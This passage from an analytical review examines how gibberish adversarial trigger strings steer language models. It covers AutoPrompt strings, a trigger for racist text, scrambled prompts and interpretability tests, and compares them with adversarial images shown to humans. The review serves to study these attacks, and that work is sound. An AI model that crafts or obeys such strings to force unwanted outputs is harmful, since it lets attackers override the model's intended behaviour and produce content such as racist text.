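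The coordinates that distinguish twins therefore affect the output, unlike the third coordinate in the example. They do not appear to be specific to gibberish, since ordinary prompts depend on them about as much. The exceptions were the first and last layers of some models, where the effect on the output was more pronounced.

The researchers ranked the coordinates by the raw difference between averages, which favours coordinates with large values and may explain this result. A coordinate that averages 100 for natural prompts and 97 for twins ranks above one that averages 1 and −1, even though the second may distinguish the prompts more cleanly. The first may matter to every prompt simply because it is large.

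Setting a coordinate to zero when it is normally near 100 also creates a state that the later layers have probably never received. A less disruptive test would replace each twin's value with the value from its original prompt. If the output stayed the same, the difference between the two values would not be necessary to produce it.

The results also do not conflict with the fragility of trigger strings. Replacing a token changes many coordinates in every layer, whereas this test changed a limited number in one layer. A string could be sensitive to token replacement without being unusually sensitive to the change made in this test.

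### Separate pathways in OPT models

Two years earlier, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) had argued in *Unnatural language processing* that gibberish follows a different path through a model than human language does. They tested two of Meta's OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on facts such as which continent a place belongs to. The human prompts were phrases like "belongs to the continent of". AutoPrompt generated five-token strings, including "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". A third method used five freely chosen vectors, which correspond to no tokens.

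The strings worked better than the human phrases. On the larger model, they led to the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the phrases and 58% for the free vectors. Yet the strings were far less predictable to the model than the phrases, with an average perplexity of about 30,000 compared with 400.

Kervadec and colleagues then compared which units of the multi-layer perceptrons each prompt activated. Such a unit responds to a particular pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds a particular vector to it. The researchers counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the places or people in the questions. They measured the overlap between two prompts as follows:

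overlap = units active for both prompts / units active for at least one

Prompts of different kinds activate different sets of units, but the sets have a good deal in common. The average overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same kind and 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. These figures are lower than the fraction of each prompt's units that the other prompt also activates. If two prompts activate equally many units, that fraction is about 50% to 80% for prompts of the same kind and 23% to 41% for prompts of different kinds.

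Different answers do not seem to explain the low overlap. If they did, pairs of prompts that led to the same answer more often should also have activated more of the same units. This was true among human prompts, where the correlation was 0.60 to 0.66 depending on the model. Between human prompts and AutoPrompt's strings, it was only 0.01 on the smaller model and 0.13 on the larger one.

Simple classifiers could also distinguish the kinds of prompt by which units were active in any layer. The researchers trained the classifiers on some factual relations and tested them on others, so they could not succeed just by recognising a subject such as geography. On average, more than 99% of the classifiers' weights were zero, so they needed only a few units per layer.

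Kervadec and colleagues went further and suggested that only natural language activates a truly linguistic circuit. They selected units that were typical of one kind of prompt and strongly influenced the output, then found which words in Wikipedia activated those units most. Units typical of human phrases responded to words like "why", "does" and "noticed". In the smaller model, units typical of AutoPrompt's strings often responded to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator".

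This is the weakest part of their case, because the strict selection left only four units for AutoPrompt's strings in each model. The researchers report similar results with looser criteria. But on the larger model, the words associated with these units included many more ordinary ones, such as "early", "complex" and "delay", and the overlap between different kinds of prompt tended to be higher. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but these results are a reason not to assume the separation is as large in today's systems.

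The study also lacked an intermediate comparison, such as telegraphic English, shuffled English or text in another language. A German question might have activated fewer of the units that an English one does. The low overlap could therefore result from unfamiliar wording of any kind, not gibberish in particular.

The effect depends on training. When Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of the larger model, the strings it found almost never led to a correct answer. They conjecture that training on ordinary text accidentally created connections through which odd units can push the model towards the right subject. They did not test this, and they list the lack of an explanation as the main limitation of their work.

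The 2025 results on 17 models also show that simple classifiers can distinguish gibberish from natural prompts using a small part of a model's internal state. The late convergence is compatible with the two kinds of prompt taking different routes to a similar output. But the ablation results give little support for a distinct pathway, since natural prompts depended on the distinguishing coordinates about as much as gibberish did. The two studies do not settle whether such a pathway exists, because one examined units inside the perceptrons and the other examined hidden states. Nobody appears to have switched off the units that Kervadec and colleagues identified to test whether this stops only the gibberish from working.

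### Does the model pay special attention to the string?

If certain tokens in the string attracted most of the model's attention, that would be a simple explanation of the string's effect. Besides their inconclusive check on DistilBERT, Subhash and colleagues gave OPT-350M the 2019 trigger for racist text and found that the trigger's last word directed much of its attention to itself. That word's own content may therefore dominate the state from which the model starts writing. But this result comes from one string, and they report no comparison with ordinary sentences that end in the same word.

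Kervadec and colleagues measured how small a share of the attention weights, starting with the largest, could make up 90% of the total. A lower score means attention is more concentrated. On the smaller OPT model, the score was 34% for human phrases and 30% for AutoPrompt's strings, a difference of less than half a token in a ten-token input. On the larger model, the scores were 31% and 29%, and both 95% intervals ran from about 17% to 85%.

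Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. An attention weight determines how much of an earlier position's vector a head takes in, but its effect also depends on that vector and on what later layers do with it. Subhash and colleagues cite research concluding that attention weights are not directly interpretable.

### Discounting the irrelevant tokens

Duan and colleagues propose that models process scrambled sentences by first discounting the irrelevant tokens and then determining how the remaining keywords are related. The evidence is better for the first step than for the second.

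They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scrambled arithmetic problems, and deleted each token in turn to measure its importance:

importance of token i = length of ( last state with all tokens − last state without token i )

Tokens that also occurred in the original sentence tended to have high importance, and most of the others had low importance. This fits the idea that the model filters out the odd tokens, but the measure doesn't show how. Attention might give them little weight, or later layers might cancel their effects.

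A separate test gives more direct support. The researchers took the original problems, kept only the 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model's prediction, and then added random tokens to some versions. These are the shares of 100 problems that four models answered correctly:

| Version of the problem | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened text | 18% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
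| Shortened text with random tokens | 17% | 16% | 23% | 28% |
| Optimised string | 42% | 50% | 41% | 75% |

The random tokens made almost no difference. Duan and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the optimised strings did much better than the shortened texts. That comparison is less fair than it looks, because in their example about starfish, the shortened text lost the number 14, which the problem requires, while the optimised string kept all the numbers.

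The keywords seem essential. When the researchers started the search without the original words and banned them from the string, the results were much worse. Instruction training matters less, since base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 38% and 42% of the scrambled problems correctly after eight examples in ordinary English.

To study the second step, putting the keywords in order, Duan and colleagues added an ordinary question token by token to the scrambled and original contexts and compared the model's states. The states became more similar as the question was added, especially at the words specific to it. The researchers conclude that the question helps the model infer the right organisation.

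However, a hidden state does not depend on later tokens, so adding the question cannot change the context's states. The rise in similarity must come from the states at the question's tokens. These tokens are the same in both versions, which by itself would make the states more alike. One test would be to put an unrelated context before the same question. If similarity rose just as much, the shared tokens could explain the rise without any reorganisation by the model.

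Duan and colleagues also projected intermediate states onto the vocabulary. In one example, the original sentence was "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500." Its scrambled version, with the noise removed, read "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". The states decoded to "a monthly $500 a salary a Ruiz a receives a receives a salary". The ending, "receives a salary", restores some of the original order, but most of the sequence follows the scrambled version. A model that only predicted likely next words at each position might produce something similar.

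Their last piece of evidence is a probe for grammar. They trained it on ordinary English sentences to estimate how far apart two words are in a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on:

estimated distance between tokens i and j = squared length of W × (h(i) − h(j))

The probe learns the matrix W, while Llama 3 8B stays unchanged. The researchers applied the probe to a scrambled version of "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". They read one part of the resulting tree as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack." But the method produces a tree for any input, even random tokens, and the researchers chose which part of this tree to read. A single example, with no random input for comparison, is weak evidence that the model recovered the grammar.

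The account also applies less well to strings like the one for Hennepin Avenue, because they lack most of the keywords that the model would need to put back in order.

### What would establish the mechanism?

Circuit discovery could answer the question more directly. As *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, researchers look for the attention heads and perceptron units responsible for a particular behaviour and try to work out the algorithm these components carry out together. They have found circuits for behaviours such as detecting repeated sequences, but as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study on harmless trigger strings.

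Such a study would probably start by breaking hidden states into interpretable features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why single coordinates are a poor guide. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has coordinates, by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. One coordinate then contributes to many features. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features by approximating each state as a sum:

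h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Most features have zero strength at any one time. A flat-earth string might activate a feature for astronomy or for conspiracy theories. Developers usually train autoencoders on ordinary text, so researchers would first have to check that the sum approximates the states for gibberish well.

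Finding an active feature would not be enough, for the same reason that a successful probe is not. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets a stricter standard that requires proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them and testing those predictions by intervening in the model.

The two flat-earth strings from 2021, one of which worked while the other failed, would suit such a test. Researchers could run GPT-2 on the failed string while replacing the strength of a proposed feature with its value from the working one, a method called activation patching. They could then calculate how much of the effect returned:

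recovered share = (patched − failed) / (working − failed)

If 60% of texts were on-topic after the working string, 2% after the failed string and 45% after patching, the feature would account for 43/58, or about 74%, of the difference. Patching in a random direction of the same length should have little effect. Conversely, removing the feature from the working string should change the subject of GPT-2's text without making it ungrammatical.

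Researchers would also have to run the same test on a readable sentence about the flat earth. If removing the feature stopped both prompts from producing the topic, the model would be processing the gibberish with machinery it also uses for ordinary language. If removing it affected only the gibberish, that would support the separate pathway that Kervadec and colleagues proposed. The model could also process the two prompts separately at first and use shared features later, which is roughly what the late convergence suggests.

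A good explanation should also predict new cases. Before GPT-2 writes anything, the strength of the proposed feature should predict which of several hundred new triggers will work better than a count of words like "earth" does. It should also predict which replacements will break a string. Success on one string would not be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an explanation of one behaviour may not carry over to another. For example, a feature that selects a topic could explain why GPT-2 writes about the earth but not why Llama 2 prints one exact sentence about Hennepin Avenue.

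## Do trigger strings show that models do not understand language?

Trigger strings do not show that models fail to understand language, but they do show that a fluent, relevant reply is weak evidence of understanding, because gibberish can produce one too. They also show that models respond in specific ways to text that people would dismiss as noise. Whether this counts against understanding depends on what "understanding" means.

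### Lobina's argument

David Lobina, who writes about language and the mind, has used strings of this kind to argue that language models do not deal in meaning. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models act on strings that are not language just as they act on language.
2. A system that grasped the meaning of language would not do this.
3. So no meaning is involved when a model processes language.

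The flat-earth string illustrates the argument. If GPT-2 writes about the earth after "sphericalitionally==" much as it does after a proper sentence, the meaning of the proper sentence seems to have had no effect on the output.

The conclusion is part of a wider view that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) calls deflationary. On this view, a language model is in effect a huge n-gram model. An n-gram model counts how often each sequence of n words occurs and predicts the next word from the counts. For example, it would compare how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a".

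Trigger strings are hard to explain on the simplest version of this view, in which a model only counts token sequences in its training text. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pythia strings never occur in Pythia's training text, so longer sequences from those strings rarely can either. A model that only counted sequences could therefore use little except the last token to predict what comes next. But earlier tokens also affect what Pythia writes, as when "creditors" led it to write about paying off debts. The effect requires more than counting, although that may still fall well short of understanding meaning.

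### Do models treat nonsense and language alike?

If the first premise is about outputs, it is true only of selected strings, which are exceptions to how models usually respond to nonsense. Given random tokens, chat models typically produce an objection, much as a person would. Even long searches often fail to find a string that works.

Many of the strings also contain readable clues, such as "Minnesota" or "aerate soil". The premise that the strings are free of language best fits those with the fewest readable clues, and researchers know least about how those work.

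In small open models, gibberish and ordinary prompts produced distinguishable internal states and activated partly different units. This conflicts with the claim that models process both kinds of prompt in the same way.

If a model uses a different process to turn gibberish into fluent text than it uses for ordinary sentences, that process may involve no meaning, and a reader cannot tell from the text which process produced it. This gives sceptics a good reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding, but it does not show that models process ordinary sentences the same way as gibberish. The more the two processes differ, the less we can learn from gibberish about how models handle language.

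The original argument is no stronger if the processing is largely the same. In that case, the gibberish might work by activating the model's representation of a subject, such as the shape of the earth. The premise would then be true, but the conclusion would still depend on the second premise and could be false.

### How people respond to nonsense

The best-studied human parallel involves pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess how an image classifier would label patterns that look meaningless. They used 48 patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet, an influential early object-recognition network. For example, AlexNet had labelled a round golden blob a bagel.

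In the first experiment, each person saw every pattern with two labels, AlexNet's label for it and a label taken at random from the other patterns. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could have done this from colour alone, since a bagel is golden and most other things are not. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a second experiment in which the two labels were AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice.

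In a later experiment, the researchers showed people the patterns with all 48 labels and asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. About 90% of the participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Similarly, the blob could have looked like a bagel to people without their mistaking it for one. AlexNet's output can't capture this distinction, because the model must assign every picture a label from its list.

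A base language model is in a similar position because it must assign probabilities to the next token after any input and cannot reject the input. GPT-2's text about the earth may therefore be closer to a forced guess than to a response to a string it treated as a sentence. A chat model can object to its input, but the search selects strings that don't produce an objection.

People also respond to image noise that they would normally ignore. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of the same photograph with no time limit. In one experiment, the first copy contained faint noise that pushed neural networks towards a wrong label, such as "cat", and the second contained faint noise that pushed them towards a different wrong label, such as "truck". The researchers asked people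 which copy looked more like a cat.

Neither answer was correct, but people leaned towards the copy that the networks scored as more cat-like, with an average bias of about 5 to 7 percentage points. The noise changed no colour value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and larger changes had larger effects. In another experiment, the second copy contained the first copy's noise flipped from left to right, so the noise was equally strong but no longer lined up with the photograph. People again favoured the copy with the unflipped noise, so they were not simply reacting to the amount of noise.

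*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes a similar effect in people who were shown pictures very briefly. When they had to choose between two wrong labels, noise added to the pictures biased them towards the label it was designed to produce.

These experiments count against the second premise as it stands. People understand pictures but also respond in systematic ways to patterns and noise that depict nothing, so responding to meaningless input does not rule out understanding.

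### How far the parallel goes

The sceptic's best reply is that people do this far less than machines. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much weaker agreement between people and machines than the original percentages suggest.

The figure of about 90% included everyone who agreed with AlexNet more often than chance, however slightly. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match AlexNet about once on average, so two matches were enough to be included. Half of the people with exactly one match were also included. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with AlexNet with this method.

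The average person agreed with the label on about 10% of the pictures, well above the chance level of 2%. But none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed on half of the pictures. A few pictures, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the object in the label, while agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues ran experiments with more difficult alternatives. AlexNet had labelled a glowing orange curve a volcano, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. Across ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%, compared with about 50% when the researchers drew the alternatives at random. The networks had been more than 99% confident of their labels when choosing from 1,000. For a new set of pictures that looked like television static, the researchers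 found no agreement above chance.

They also used pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Two networks chosen at random agreed on more than 90% of these pictures, while a network and a person agreed on about 10%. The networks evidently shared a way of classifying the pictures that people lacked.

So people and machines differ greatly in degree, and perhaps in kind. A tiny change to any picture can make a standard network put it in any other category. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture", that no tiny change to a picture of bananas would make a person see a crocodile, which would be a difference in kind. A bias of a few percentage points in people's forced choices does not refute the conjecture.

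*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) comes closer to refuting it. The experiments used networks trained to resist small changes to images. Changes designed with these networks made people stop reporting the original category about 90% of the time. The changes were well above the size the networks had learned to resist, but smaller than the typical difference between two natural photographs. Changes of similar size designed with ordinary networks had very little effect on people. The 90% figure measures how often people stopped reporting the original category, which is easier to achieve than making them report any chosen category.

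A version of the crocodile test can be applied to text. On Vicuna-7B, the search found a string for 91% of target sentences of up to 10 tokens, regardless of their topic. It seems unlikely that similar strings exist for most people and most short sentences. A person who read the Hennepin Avenue string would also know that it was nonsense, even if they guessed "Minnesota". Llama 2 assigns the string a very low probability, which in a sense marks the text as odd, but nothing in its reply indicates this.

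The comparison between pictures and text remains indirect because nobody appears to have given people a large set of trigger strings and asked them to choose the resulting topic from a list. The wrong answers on that list would need to be hard to rule out, as in the volcano example. For the Hennepin Avenue string, the list should include several streets in Minnesota.

### Do the strings exploit real patterns?

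One explanation of the gap between people and machines is that machines notice useful patterns that people miss. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this case for pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry it looks. For a classifier with two labels, y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

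average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose ear shape has an average score of 0.9 for telling dogs from cats, and an attacker can lower this by 0.1. Its worst-case score is 0.8, so it is robust. A faint texture might have an average score of 0.3, which an attacker can lower by 0.5. The texture is useful for ordinary pictures, but its worst-case score is −0.2, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features, because it measures only how well they predict the label.

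Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by building a set of pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "cat".
2. Change the picture very slightly, so that a standard classifier labels it "cat".
3. Add it to a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on this set, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

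The new classifier achieved good accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the slight changes must have contained patterns that real pictures of cats also contain. If the changes had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about cats. This could also explain why a change that fools one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

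If the same were true of text, trigger strings would be weaker evidence that models do not understand language. A model that responded to "wiki" and a pair of braces by writing like an encyclopedia would be using a real regularity of written text, just as a person recognises a letter by its layout.

Some features of the strings fit this account. For example, the last token of a Pythia string links naturally to the start of the continuation. But the token pairs inside the strings are mostly unnatural, and the strings often fail to work on other models. Both facts suggest that at least some of the effect comes from peculiarities of the individual model.

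Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. They cite examples constructed by Nakkiran that do not, and a new classifier trained on those examples learns nothing that carries over to ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the hidden patterns count as useful features, because researchers extract them with the help of supervised classifiers. So a string's success does not by itself show that it uses a real pattern in language.

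A comparable experiment with text would start from favourable film reviews. Researchers would add gibberish to each review to make a classifier rate it as negative, label all the reviews negative, and train a new model on them. Each review would need a different string, because the new model could simply memorise a fixed one such as "zoning tapping fiennes". If the new model could then classify ordinary reviews, the gibberish would have to contain real information about negative reviews.

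### What models can learn from scrambled text

The experiments by Duan and colleagues are the nearest equivalent for text to the work on pictures. They argue that strings that look like noise to people can hold information that models use. Models kept much of their accuracy in answering questions when given scrambled sentences. For models that the search had not used, average accuracy on questions about invented facts was 80% with the scrambled sentences and 98% with the originals. For arithmetic, it was 54% and 88%.

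For the first set, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 short statements about companies and people that do not exist, and the researchers kept 100 varied ones. One was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and its questions asked what EcoGardens had launched and which company had launched the initiative. A program marked an answer correct if it contained the right keywords.

A model can answer some of these questions without understanding the sentence. If a string contains only one company name and the question asks for a company, the model can copy the name. This may help explain why the models answered about half of the questions correctly from the shuffled words alone.

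Duan and colleagues added the arithmetic problems for this reason. They chose 100 fairly simple ones from GSM8K, a public collection of school problems. In the example about Carly's starfish, the answer is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. A model that had only the three numbers might calculate 5 × 14 + 7 = 77, so the model also has to recover which number goes with which animal. General knowledge still helps, because starfish usually have five arms.

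On these problems, models scored twice as high on average with the optimised strings as with shuffled words. This is the best evidence in the study that models recovered relations between the words as well as the words themselves. The two models used in the search averaged 31%, compared with 74% on the original problems. They did no better than the other models, so the strings did not depend on quirks of those two.

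The results also held up when the researchers gave the string and the question in separate turns of a conversation. The other models then averaged 86% on invented facts and 51% on arithmetic. Individual results varied more. Llama 3 8B answered 50% of the scrambled problems and 58% of the originals in the single-turn test, but 40% and 77% in the conversation.

When Duan and colleagues asked for a translation of the strings into natural language, the output matched the original sentence exactly for 56% of the invented facts and 66% of the arithmetic problems. This is less surprising than the other results because the search selected strings for this task.

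In the fine-tuning experiment, Duan and colleagues tested whether models could learn from such strings. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. They used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions so that the search could handle them. They then replaced each instruction with a scrambled version, kept the ordinary answer, and trained three base models on the result.

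They needed controls because a model can learn a good deal from the answers alone, such as their tone and layout. In one control, they replaced the instructions with the same number of random tokens. In another, they left the instructions empty. These are the overall scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many tests:

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
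|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Scrambled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |

Training on scrambled instructions worked almost as well as training on ordinary ones. In a separate test, GPT-4o compared answers from the two kinds of models. Those trained on scrambled instructions won between 47% and 52% of the comparisons, where 50% means equal quality.

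Training with scrambled instructions worked better than training with empty ones, but for the two smaller models the advantage was only two or three percentage points. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B did better after training with empty instructions (57.9%) than with ordinary ones (54.5%). The instructions mattered more for questions that required a written answer. On those, the same model scored 58.3% after ordinary instructions, 55.4% after scrambled ones and 46.7% after empty ones.

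Because the search began with the original words, the final strings inevitably contain some of them, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. The study lacks the most important control, training on the shuffled words without any search, which would have shown whether the models learned from the optimised gibberish or just from the keywords. Random tokens and empty instructions remove both, so they cannot separate the two effects.

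In the experiment on pictures, Ilyas and colleagues made the visible content point to the wrong label, so the new classifier had to rely on the hidden patterns. But the visible words in the scrambled instructions point to the right answer, so the comparison with hidden features in pictures is looser than the title suggests.

Models can also get better at reading this kind of gibberish. Duan and colleagues trained models on scrambled arithmetic problems and tested them on new scrambled problems. The models scored 31.8% on average, compared with 20.6% after training on ordinary problems, 14.5% on empty ones and 11.9% on random tokens. The strings must therefore have regularities that carry over from one to another. A model might simply learn to ignore stray symbols and piece together disordered words, as people can. Overall, training on scrambled problems was less effective than training on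 ordinary ones, and the researchers suspect that many problems were too long for the search to scramble well.

These results count only partly against Lobina's argument. If models recover who bought what and how many from scrambled sentences, then it is wrong to say that no content is involved when they respond to gibberish. But a sentence that still contains most of its words is a poor example of something that is not language. The strings worked much less well without those words, so the results may not apply to strings like the one for Hennepin Avenue.

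### Three senses of understanding

People who disagree about whether models understand language often have different abilities in mind. Trigger strings are more relevant to some of these abilities than to others.

If understanding means using ordinary language correctly, a model understands a sentence when it responds appropriately, for example by answering a question or following an instruction. Trigger strings provide very little evidence about this kind of understanding, because a model's correct answers to ordinary questions remain correct even if it also responds to gibberish. Adding a string to ordinary text can damage performance, as in the film-review experiment, but that makes the ability fragile and doesn't show that it is absent.

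Tests with unfamiliar instructions are more informative. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models rules for invented languages, with no examples of correct output. They were challenging a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" idea, which takes its name from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. In this version, everything a model does comes from surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow or appear near which others. The researchers designed the rules so that these patterns would favour a wrong answer.

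They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode, using 50 outputs per rule for each. One group of tasks involved pairs of letters that are rare in English. Models received either a plain request for an English story, the same request with a list of the rare pairs in the prompt, or a request for a story in a language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the cleaned outputs:

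| Model | Plain request | Rare pairs listed, English requested | Invented language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

The second and third prompts contained the same rare pairs, but the models used them heavily only when the instruction called for it. The pairs' presence in the prompt also had a small effect when the models were supposed to write English. This is similar to the effect of a trigger string, though weaker, because text in the prompt influenced the output regardless of its role. The same models could follow the meaning of an instruction and still be influenced by the exact text in it.

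In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a text and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original, all the models chose less similar verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary English tend to be related.

The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In one system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, the same endings mark the future, the past and the present, respectively. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. This task had about 15 such constraints, and all the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. A reply that merely copied pieces of the prompt could also do that, so the occasional exact matches are better evidence.

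A second translation task removed this shortcut by requiring symbols that did not appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had zero. The base Llama model had also failed to reliably separate the two uses of rare letter pairs. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that some models sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction, but say explicitly that they are not evidence of understanding equivalent to a person's. The results are enough to reject the strong parrot hypothesis for the models that succeeded, but they do not show how those models process gibberish.

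**Internal representation of meaning.** A model could respond correctly for the wrong reasons, so some people say that a system understands only if it has suitable internal states. Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels. At the first, a model has a single representation for different descriptions of the same thing. At the second, it connects these representations to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the third, it finds a rule that unifies many facts instead of memorising each one.

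Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first level is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages and for pictures of it, and its strongest activity was specific to that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also require the feature to play a causal role in what the model does, in reply to the objection that any good predictor will contain something that correlates with the bridge, and that a correlation is not a concept. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude steered conversations on any topic to the bridge, and even claimed to be the bridge.

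A topic trigger might do something similar through the input, by activating a feature for its subject unusually strongly. If so, its success would depend on a representation of meaning, contrary to Lobina's conclusion. But it might also work by making a few opening words more likely, after which the model continues its own text as usual. Trigger strings could be good evidence about this sense of understanding, but only once researchers have run feature tests like those described earlier.

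Finding a trigger that bypassed such features would not show whether the model uses them to process ordinary language. Beckmann and Queloz argue that simple heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model, so researchers have to ask which of them handles a particular task. A model could use connected facts to process "What is the capital of Minnesota?" and shallow associations to process the Hennepin Avenue string.

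**Human-like limits on what counts as meaningful.** A third standard requires a system to treat roughly the same things as meaningful as people do, and to recognise the rest as noise. Trigger strings are direct evidence that the models tested do not meet this standard. For example, Llama 2 produces a specific sentence about Minneapolis from a string that does not state that sentence in any language or code. The experiments with pictures show that human limits are not perfectly sharp either, but they do not suggest that people are nearly as easy to steer.

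Lobina's second premise is plausible only if understanding includes this third standard. One can define the word that way, but the definition also excludes abilities that look like understanding. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could sometimes follow an instruction written in Byzantine musical symbols. Most people would take the symbols for decoration, and the model differed from them because it found a real message.
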